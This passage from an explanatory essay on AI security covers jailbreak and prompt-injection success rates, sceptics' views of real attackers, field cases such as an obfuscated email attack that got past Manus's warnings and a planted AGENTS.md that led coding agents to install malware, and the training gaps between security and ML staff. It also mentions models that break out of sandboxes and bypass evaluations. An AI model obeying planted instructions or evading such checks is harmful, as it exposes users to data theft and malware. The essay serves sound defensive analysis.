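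The rates are not strictly comparable across defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks, measures of success and attacks. Even within the table, a gap of a few points may be due to chance, and the Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible.

The 12 defences also leave out an important kind, plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL. In these, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside text, so planted text cannot add one. The researchers skipped these designs because their attack would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. They add that the designs work for a limited range of tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or filter to recognise hostile text, but it did not test limiting what that text can make the model do, which was also the better repair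 for the email assistant.

### Deployed safeguards take longer to break

Companies that sell AI systems can combine several defences, keep the details private and ban abusive accounts. Their products may therefore be harder to break than a published defence tested alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its experts take to break these products.

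According to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. These techniques override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. But the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

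AISI saw this improvement only for certain models and kinds of request. The trade association techUK notes in its summary of the findings that protection varies substantially by developer and type of misuse.

Several hours of expert work is not much for a determined attacker, who has to do it only once. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can use it for many requests, and share it with people who could never have found it, until the developer blocks it. However, AISI's times come from practised specialists, and a beginner working alone might take far longer or give up. A safeguard that an expert can break in a day may therefore still stop most casual misuse.

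Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI noticed that it had weakened in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and adjusted which high-risk requests the two models refuse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this from the company's November 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model).

Stronger safeguards usually block more harmless requests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the company had also temporarily widened its safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms. Developers may be able to block fewer harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version in Anthropic's early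 testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust, but the article mentions no outside test of that claim.

### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Measured success rates for prompt injection fell sharply during 2026, at least for the leading closed models, but they depend heavily on the model's task and the number of attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

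Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has produced similar figures for other Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports those for Opus 4.5. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column of the table gives the rate calculated with the earlier formula for repeated tries, which assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

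| Claude model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so only the last two are directly comparable. But in every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because a success rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose attacks never succeed on half the cases and succeed 10% of the time on the other half. The average rate is 5%, but even after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about half the cases, which includes almost all the easy ones and none of the hard ones.

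Safeguards around the model account for part of the improvement. In May 2026 an agent that used Opus 4.8 to browse the web obeyed planted text in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. In July Anthropic reported that the rate without safeguards had fallen to 3.7% with Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the rate for Opus 5 browser agents as zero across 129 scenarios, presumably with the safeguards on. That result is impressive, but the true rate could still be about 2% per scenario, even if real attackers were no better than the test's.

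More capable models are not reliably safer. In Anthropic's test without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed planted instructions 29.7% of the time, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did so only 0.9% of the time. Opus 5.5, released in September, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test Anthropic reported, but the company warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

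Anthropic's safeguards seem to have done better than the filters in Nasr and colleagues' experiment. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks on Opus 4.5, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with the improved safeguards. But the attacker was Anthropic's own, and the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

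Developers also differ in how hard they test. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported resistance only to known attacks, in one setting. In July, *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to be informative, and that the company had trained a stronger automated attacker. The same month, Anthropic published Gray Swan results in which attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, barely below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The figure for Meta's Muse Spark was 16.5%.

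By December 2026 there was a wide gap between the best and worst models in resistance to attack. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of being compromised across 15 attacks on Gray Swan's public tracker, with the Claude models close behind, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company's choice of model may therefore matter more than any defence it adds afterwards.

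These results are much better than those of the 12 defences, but the attackers had less time. When Nasr and colleagues' search program beat GPT-5 Mini with no defence, it needed a median of 58 queries. A test that stopped after 15 would have missed most of those successes and made the model look far safer. A 2% success rate within 15 attempts therefore doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with 800 attempts and the chance to study each result. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes.

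A model that attackers can still break may take much more effort to break than before, and how much this helps depends on what limits the attacker. If every attempt has the same chance of success, cutting that chance from 0.5% to 0.2% raises the average number of attempts needed from 200 to 500. For the stranger in the email case, sending 300 more emails takes almost no effort, so the improvement helps mainly if the company notices the failed ones and blocks the sender. Needing 40 times as many hours of expert work could stop someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon and cannot find a ready-made jailbreak, because few people have the skill and the developer may close the account before they finish.

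## The case that the attackers' advantage is overstated

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, detailed feedback and no penalty for failing. Sceptics object that real attackers rarely have all of this and seldom need it, because cruder methods work well enough. They accept that attackers can fool models, but they doubt that this takes much special knowledge of machine learning, and they think conventional security could prevent most of the damage.

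Much of the research behind this view dates from 2022 and 2023, when the usual target was a classifier, such as a spam filter, that only labels its input. Some of the arguments don't apply well to language models that act on what they read.

### Guessing instead of calculating

Many attacks in the research literature use gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show which changes to an input will shift its output most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals use simpler methods. The question came out of a seminar that summer where, according to Apruzzese and colleagues' slides, people from industry kept remarking that "Real attackers guess".

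The researchers first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" brought up two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" brought up six. They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector, which used several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that someone might have designed to fool the model. The others were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

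The 100 pages used crude tricks. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of them, used a blurry logo on 23, cropped something on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so many of the pages used more than one. Phishers have used such methods for decades against software that reads text in images, and none of the tricks requires knowing how the detector works.

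Criminals also have little financial reason to do anything cleverer. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not calculating an input that fools a model.

The study is better evidence that crude tricks are common than that sophisticated ones are rare. Its sample came from pages that made the detector unsure, so the analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

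Later studies of similar detectors mostly reached the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) manually analysed 6,000 phishing-detector failures and again found simple strategies, such as removing the logo that a detector tries to match. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't access such a system's gradients and ordinarily can't query it, so blind changes are the most practical attack.

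A blogger who writes as 5stars217 replied in *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients* that the best-funded attackers steal or copy defenders' models and study them. In an experiment for the post, the blogger trained a phishing detector on public data, looked at which features it relied on, and found that adding page elements meant for visually impaired users made it less likely to flag a page. Anyone who saw only the resulting page would probably think the phisher had guessed. An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

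Still, 5stars217 gives an example that favours the sceptics. Criminals have broken into machine-learning platforms where they could have stolen models or poisoned data, but they mostly used the processors to mine cryptocurrency.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would pass them. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winners needed 320 queries and the fourth-placed team, which probably automated its attack, needed 9,982. The first- and third-placed teams relied on something the detectors' makers had missed, but it was conventional knowledge of how web pages work.

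### How much access researchers assume

An attack that works in a paper may need access that companies don't give attackers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks. They concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker".

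Only 4.1% of respondents described a system open to white-box evasion, where an outsider can both obtain the model and send it inputs, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. A quarter gave outsiders no access to their training data, model, inputs or outputs. The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could make and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

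| Queries allowed or needed | Share of respondents allowing this many | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Hardly any company set a limit in that range, but those that allow unlimited queries also allow that many. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be feasible against about 24% of the companies' systems, and one that needs only a few would be feasible against up to 44%.

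The pattern for poisoning is similar. Of 16 papers on the subject, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, whereas 72% of respondents said outsiders could not reach their training data. But 48% further trained a model made by someone else, so an attacker could poison that model instead.

These are the respondents' own accounts of what outsiders can reach, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater. They also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey reveals little about systems like the email assistant, which accepts text from any stranger by design.

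### Eight alleged attacks

Another way to test the attackers' advantage is to look for people whom attacks have harmed. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed eight well-known cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks. They asked whether each attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, whether the attack would have achieved that goal, and whether measures outside machine learning could have stopped it. They also noted whether the attack had happened only in a laboratory, or whether its discoverers had reported it to the company.

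| Target | What happened | Objection or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers added text from the product's list of safe files to malware, which then passed as harmless | They reported it; hardening the model was one of the few remedies |
| Translation service | Academics copied the model by querying it | They copied one language pair, and such services support over 100 languages |
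| Face-recognition company | A misconfigured server exposed its data and code | An ordinary security lapse, which outsiders reported |
| Face recognition | Academics defeated it with a printed patch on a hat | The patch itself attracts attention |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy from data the filter added to emails | They reported it; other layers of the product still worked |
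| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to obtain $77 million | Fingerprints or registration in person |
| Google search | Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing copied its results, which Microsoft denied | Neither side needed machine learning |
| Voice identification | Academics played a sound that let an impostor pass | It needed a known room; accept only registered devices |

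Only the tax fraud involved criminals and a known loss, and there a better identity check would have helped more than a better model.

Raff and colleagues also ask when it is worth training a model to resist attack, which usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and the hardened model stops all of them but loses *z* in accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models do equally well when *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if the hardened model is at least 94.05% accurate.

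The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack is only as damaging as an ordinary mistake. If an attack is ten times as damaging, the comparison favours hardening as long as accuracy stays above about 86%. If it is a hundred times as damaging, the threshold falls to about 47%. These figures leave out training, which can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing for a hardened model. Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can be much more damaging than mistakes, and recommend hardening for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

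Their review also excluded attacks carried out by human effort alone, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. That made sense in a study of attacks by algorithm. But the main worry for language models is now an attacker who types sentences until the model complies, and the review isn't evidence that such attacks are rare.

### What defenders know and attackers don't

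The sceptics also point to information that only defenders have. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers that protect Facebook from spam. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for unusual activity, such as acting too fast. The fourth examines the content of the post, and most research papers attack only the models in that layer.

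A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer of defense was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, wait, or quietly lower the limit on how often a suspicious account can post. The same post can get different responses at different times.

This makes it much harder to learn from failure. Like an attacker who can't see a model's scores, the spammer can't solve the layers one at a time and may need far more attempts. The first layer is also meant to stop anyone from making many attempts quickly.

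Security suppliers also have records from many customers. 5stars217, who writes from the attacker's side, says suppliers have long-term access to both attacks and ordinary activity across all those customers. A supplier that sees a new attack on one customer can start looking for it at all the others, while an attacker usually sees only the results of their own attempts.

Systems that outsiders can't buy or query are even harder to study. CSET points out that an attacker may have to break in during development to find a flaw. Once inside, the attacker could also create a flaw by sabotaging the work. That threat is serious, but it starts with an ordinary break-in, which conventional defenders know how to look for.

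Attackers can erode these advantages. They can buy many defensive products and test them in private, as 5stars217 notes. The researchers who beat Proofpoint's filter built their copy of it from information exposed by the product. In Nasr and colleagues' test of MELON, the attacker gained more from trial and error than from later being given full knowledge of the defence.

Logs help only if someone can recognise the attack in them. A planted message worded like an ordinary request looks much like other emails. The company in the email case may have a complete record of the theft and still not notice it, because the record shows its own assistant using its own account to open files and send mail.

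### Ordinary permissions and old components

Many professional testers argue that, however much attackers know, most of the damage comes through conventional weaknesses, so conventional controls can limit it. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) says he mostly finds old mistakes in new systems. He is a vice-president at SpecterOps, a company that tests clients' security by attacking them. The typical corporate AI system he sees is a chatbot connected to email, documents and customer records. To make it useful quickly, companies give it more access than they would normally allow.

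His example is the attack on Drift, a chatbot sold by the company Salesloft. The attackers broke into one system, found credentials there and used them to steal OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another on a user's behalf. The tokens gave them access to more systems and sensitive data. They did not need to fool the model, because anyone who held the chatbot's credentials could exploit its connections.

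Microsoft gives a similar example in its report on testing 100 generative AI products. An application that processed video with AI contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests the attacker could not send directly, for instance to machines inside the company's network. An attacker might have used this flaw to gain further privileges. It had nothing to do with the model, and the usual repair is to update the component. In the abstract of a talk on the same work, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (BlueHat India, 2024), the team says that prompt injection gets the attention but traditional failures "are still top billing", and cites credentials left in the source code of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

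In *How Google Does It*, Google's testers conclude that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company builds the model into a product and lets it take actions (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). A model on its own is rarely worth attacking, except to steal it.

Incident reports from 2026 fit this pattern. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a list that OWASP compiled for the third quarter. Apart from breaches by AI agents during laboratory tests, the main entry was a pair of self-spreading programs that infected software packages. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages, and the malware also used the configuration files of AI coding assistants. Almost all of OWASP's recommendations are conventional, such as isolating networks and limiting what each credential can do.

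None of these sources measures how much of the damage each kind of attack caused. Van Tuyl's company specialises in attacks on identities and access, so it is likely to find many such flaws, just as a specialist in models would find many jailbreaks. The testers' agreement is still some evidence, because Microsoft and Google employ people to look for both kinds of flaw.

A more serious difficulty is that some permissions are essential to the product. A company can stop a summarising assistant from sending mail, but an assistant that answers mail has to send it, and one that shops has to pay. People are granting these permissions quickly. Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browser and 20% to financial accounts. Conventional controls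 can still cap payments or require a person to approve them, but every approval removes some of the convenience the customer wanted.

Van Tuyl himself regards prompt injection as the biggest new problem. He compares it to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and warns that the danger comes from systems that both read untrusted text and take actions. Fabian and Rosenblatt make the same comparison and add that such attacks don't require a PhD.

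Real attackers have been found to guess. An attacker without gradients needed luck or long experience to find the right trick against a classifier, but may be able to attack a language model by writing a plausible instruction in English and trying again when it fails. Attackers' lack of gradients therefore gives defenders little protection. The ease of guessing also weakens the claim that attackers know more, since an attack that any fluent writer could devise requires hardly any private knowledge.

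### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

If language models are so easy to attack, there should be real attacks by now, but many of the best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations. Collard's *Beware the poisoned prompt* mentions EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that closely resembles the email case, since instructions hidden in an email could make an AI assistant leak documents. Its listing as a vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) does not mean that anyone used it to steal. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, by routes ranging from the browser extension Claude for Chrome to an agent's poisoned memory.

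Another demonstration shows why it helps to know both threat models. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. Manus flagged the first attempts as malicious and warned its user. The researchers then wrote their message in JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a few characters. While trying to decode it, Manus ran the message as a program on its server and warned the user only afterwards, according to TechRadar. The test code was harmless, and the flaw no longer exists. The attack combined a model's tendency to process whatever it receives with a coding trick of the kind web specialists know.

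Attempts by criminals are also on record. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described two searches of the public web for hidden instructions to AI agents. Google examined an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Some of the instructions it found were pranks, such as "Tweet like a bird", but others tried to steal passwords for programs or delete a user's files. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would triple it in a year. The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents able to make one. The people who planted the instructions often hid them from human readers by shrinking the text to a single pixel or making it almost transparent.

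Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that attackers were sharing tools. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The next month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

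These figures measure attempts rather than harm, because a search of web pages can count the traps but not the agents that fell into them. In March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt still described real attacks on AI as rare. They may be rare because criminals have easier ways to make money, as the sceptics would expect. They may also only seem rare because victims don't notice them, as the thousands of successful attacks that were concealed in Dziemian and colleagues' competition suggest.

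Defenders can also use prompt injection to learn about their visitors. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud-computing business had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data on the user's machine and for the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse, though to the agents' owners the company was the attacker. It said it would stop sending them.

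The clearest malicious case involved a file named AGENTS.md, which researchers at Forever Security say they found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents treat files with that name as a source of instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The company never established how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. The researchers later reproduced the attack with two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

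That account comes from a single security company with an interest in the threat, but if it is accurate, the case supports both sides of the argument. The attacker needed only a text file and the knowledge that agents follow instructions in files with that name, not gradients or access to the model. The malware was two years old. Forever Security says the AI companies have no bug to patch, because the agents are working as designed. Its mostly conventional advice is to avoid starting an agent in the Downloads folder, keep it in a restricted environment, and make it ask before it acts.

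## Why few people know both threat models

Conventional security and adversarial machine learning developed over roughly the same years, but in different places. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web-server software because of an error in one line of code. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with programmers to fix the flaws it knew about. That work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security checks for each stage of building a program. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that 122 organisations had adopted some form of it.

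Mostly academics studied attacks on learned behaviour. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2004 paper on evading spam filters as early work in the field. Many later researchers studied one model at a time, without the software a company would build around it.

The two groups also took up red teaming at different times. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the US National Security Agency was using red teams to test classified systems in the 1980s. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of the practice unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Many AI red teamers therefore adopted the name without experience of red teaming in the military or cybersecurity.

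### Security staff trusted the models

Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations with fairly mature machine-learning projects. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though at some organisations one person did both jobs.

Only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. All of them considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was far more worried about phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about protection, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28.)

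Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries, such as Google's TensorFlow, had already been tested against these attacks, as they might reasonably assume of ordinary software from a large company. But a library only provides the tools for training a model, and a model trained with flawless code can still learn behaviour that an attacker can exploit. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to handle robustness.

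The sample was so small that, even if Kumar and colleagues had chosen the organisations at random, 5 out of 28 would be compatible with a true share from about 6% to 37%. They did not choose at random, and ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, so ordinary businesses probably knew less.

In a later experiment, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 Carnegie Mellon University students who were keen on security. Fourteen had played capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string. Nine said these contests had taught them about attacks on websites, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way.

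The students then had 15 minutes for each of two new challenges. Twelve solved the first, which only required giving a model suitable sentences until it classified products confidently. Nobody solved the second, which required poisoning a bakery chatbot's training data so that it mistook one product for another. The students may have failed because they knew too little about poisoning, but about half said they needed more time, and the challenge was a first version that may have been badly designed.

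### Data scientists learned little about attacks

The people who build models have the opposite gap in their training. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 of them at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, after two multinationals refused to take part. Each participant drew the steps their system used to turn data into predictions, then discussed where an attacker might interfere.

Of the 14 interviewees who described their background, 9 had a PhD and 12 had taken lectures or seminars in machine learning, while 6 had some training in security. Even so, many of the interviewees switched from one threat model to the other without noticing. One began by discussing evasion, where the attacker only alters an input, and ended by wondering how an attacker would get the company's access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software package, but the interviewers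 meant a pattern, planted through the training data, that makes a model give the answer the attacker chose.

All thirteen participants who mentioned a defence named a conventional one, such as encryption or passwords. Eight also used a technique that makes a model harder to attack, such as retraining it, but often for another purpose, like improving its accuracy. Five did not mention attacks on the model until the interviewers asked.

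Mixing the two subjects is sometimes reasonable. One participant thought that a poisoner would first have to break into Google's cloud. This would be roughly right for a company that trains only on its own data, but wrong for one that trains on whatever its users upload. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether practitioners should treat the two kinds of threat separately. Most of their participants described a whole chain of steps, sometimes with several models, which gave them an advantage over academic researchers. A conventional tester would also start from the whole system.

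In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) studied the reasons for this lack of knowledge. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

One reason was that nobody required participants to learn about adversarial machine learning. They said the field produces more new work than anyone can read, so they learned what their projects, employers and degrees demanded. Employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered adversarial machine learning at university, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. The others who knew of it had mostly learned about it from podcasts, blogs or research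 papers, which several found hard to understand or apply. Colleagues usually help with hard papers, but only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, had colleagues who were experts in both security and machine learning.

Participants also had trouble judging whether their own systems were at risk. They measured accuracy before releasing a model, but accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't measure how the model handles inputs chosen to cause an error. Only one participant tested for attacks before release, and none monitored for them afterwards. Some tried to break their models by hand, but they mostly looked for accidental problems, such as an unexpected format or a very large number.

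People could know that an attack existed and still misjudge the access it required. One participant, whose company offered its models to customers over the internet, had heard of evasion but believed that an attacker would have to get deep into the company's internal systems to use it. In fact, an attacker can often do it with the same access as a paying customer.

### Nobody was responsible for the model

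Mink and colleagues found a third group of barriers in how companies divide work. A participant who built models for a bank said of the security team, "We have never worked on a project together", but assumed that the team would stop any attack before it reached the models. A client with permission to query a model, however, has already passed the security team's checks and may be able to extract private data through queries that look normal.

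The machine-learning work was itself divided. Poisoned data enters during collection, someone has to catch it then or during training, and the harm appears only once the model is in use. Several data scientists did not know how their data was gathered or checked, and one engineer who gathered data knew little about the models that would use it. Some still considered the data safe because it came from inside the company or from a client.

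When the interviewers asked who should protect the model, different participants named the security programmers, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company. Four of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' study likewise thought a client or another team was responsible. Kumar and colleagues found that security analysts were relying on the makers of the software. These answers come from different companies, so they don't prove that two teams at the same company were each waiting for the other to act. But if everyone at a company thought this way, no one would test the model.

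Defences also had to compete with deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One participant said a bank cared too much about accuracy to give any up, so the security staff would have to adapt. The defence contractor's employee estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year, including everything they needed.

Neglecting the subject may be reasonable if attacks on models are as rare as the sceptics believe. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and one who worked on medical systems could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Only one of Mink and colleagues' participants, an employee of a defence contractor, recalled having to consider such attacks in an assigned task, and that person said the company saw them all the time. Companies may simply train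 people when they need to.

A company can't know whether attacks are rare unless it looks for them, and nobody in Mink and colleagues' study was looking. A company that believes attacks are rare won't pay staff to learn about them, and without such staff it is unlikely to find out if it is wrong. The interviews don't show whether a company has correctly judged the risk to be low or has never checked.

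The participants were also an unusual group. Mink and colleagues sought variety and did not claim the sample was representative. People who take freelance jobs may have less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff do. Most participants worked on forecasting or classification, and none named a chatbot or an AI agent as their project. Prompt injection has since had far more publicity than the attacks they were asked about, so awareness has probably grown. The division between the teams may have changed more slowly.

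### Whether a security background makes the difference

Kakkad and colleagues claim to have found that people with security training worry more about attacks on models, and no similar link for a background in machine learning. If the link with security training is real, companies could close much of the gap by teaching data scientists some security. The evidence is an online survey of 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the others through the researchers' university alumni network.

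The analysed survey question measured how relevant respondents thought security was to machine learning, which is not quite the same as how worried they were.

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security education (7 people) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No security education (5 people) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The people without security education were more likely to call security extremely relevant, so any pattern here would count against the claim.

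The statistics are also wrong. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. It keeps the row and column totals fixed, assumes that education and answers are unrelated, and calculates the probability of getting a table at least as unlikely as the real one. Of the 792 ways to choose which 7 of the 12 people have a security education, 28 give exactly this table, a probability of 3.5%. Kakkad and colleagues reported this figure, which is below the usual 5% threshold, as the result of the test. They should have added the probabilities of the other tables that are at least as unlikely.

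The paper should have added the tables that are even less likely. Those add 29 ways, for a total of 57 out of 792, or 7.2%, which is above the threshold. For years of experience in security, the paper gives 1.7%, but the correct figure is about 80%. The table that appears to cover machine-learning education gives 6.7%, almost the same as for security education, so the contrast between the two backgrounds disappears.

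Even a correct analysis of 12 people would not have settled much. If one of the seven people with a security education had answered "extremely" instead of "moderately", the 7.2% would have become 14.8%.

Other studies have mixed results. According to Mink and colleagues, an earlier survey led by Grosse found that practitioners' prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how concerned they were. Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 72 practitioners and found low awareness, which Bieringer and colleagues report did not depend on general level of education.

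In their interviews, Bieringer and colleagues found no strong link between what participants had studied and what they understood. One participant who claimed a good knowledge of the attacks seemed to think that poisoning affected only neural networks, though it can affect other models too. Another, who claimed no security training, correctly explained how someone could copy the company's model by sending it 100,000 images and recording the results.

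### What red teams write about

The same division appears among people whose job is to attack systems. Sinha and colleagues argue for merging AI and cyber red teams. They draw on a review in which several of them compared the stages of a test mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teams with those mentioned in 69 papers on cyber red teams.

In a conventional test, the testers and the system's owner first agree on goals and limits. The testers then scan the system for ways in, analyse the weaknesses they find and exploit some of them. All 99 AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, but none reported agreeing on goals and limits, scanning, analysing weaknesses or exploiting a conventional flaw. The 69 cyber papers covered more of the stages, though none of them reported exploiting an AI component.

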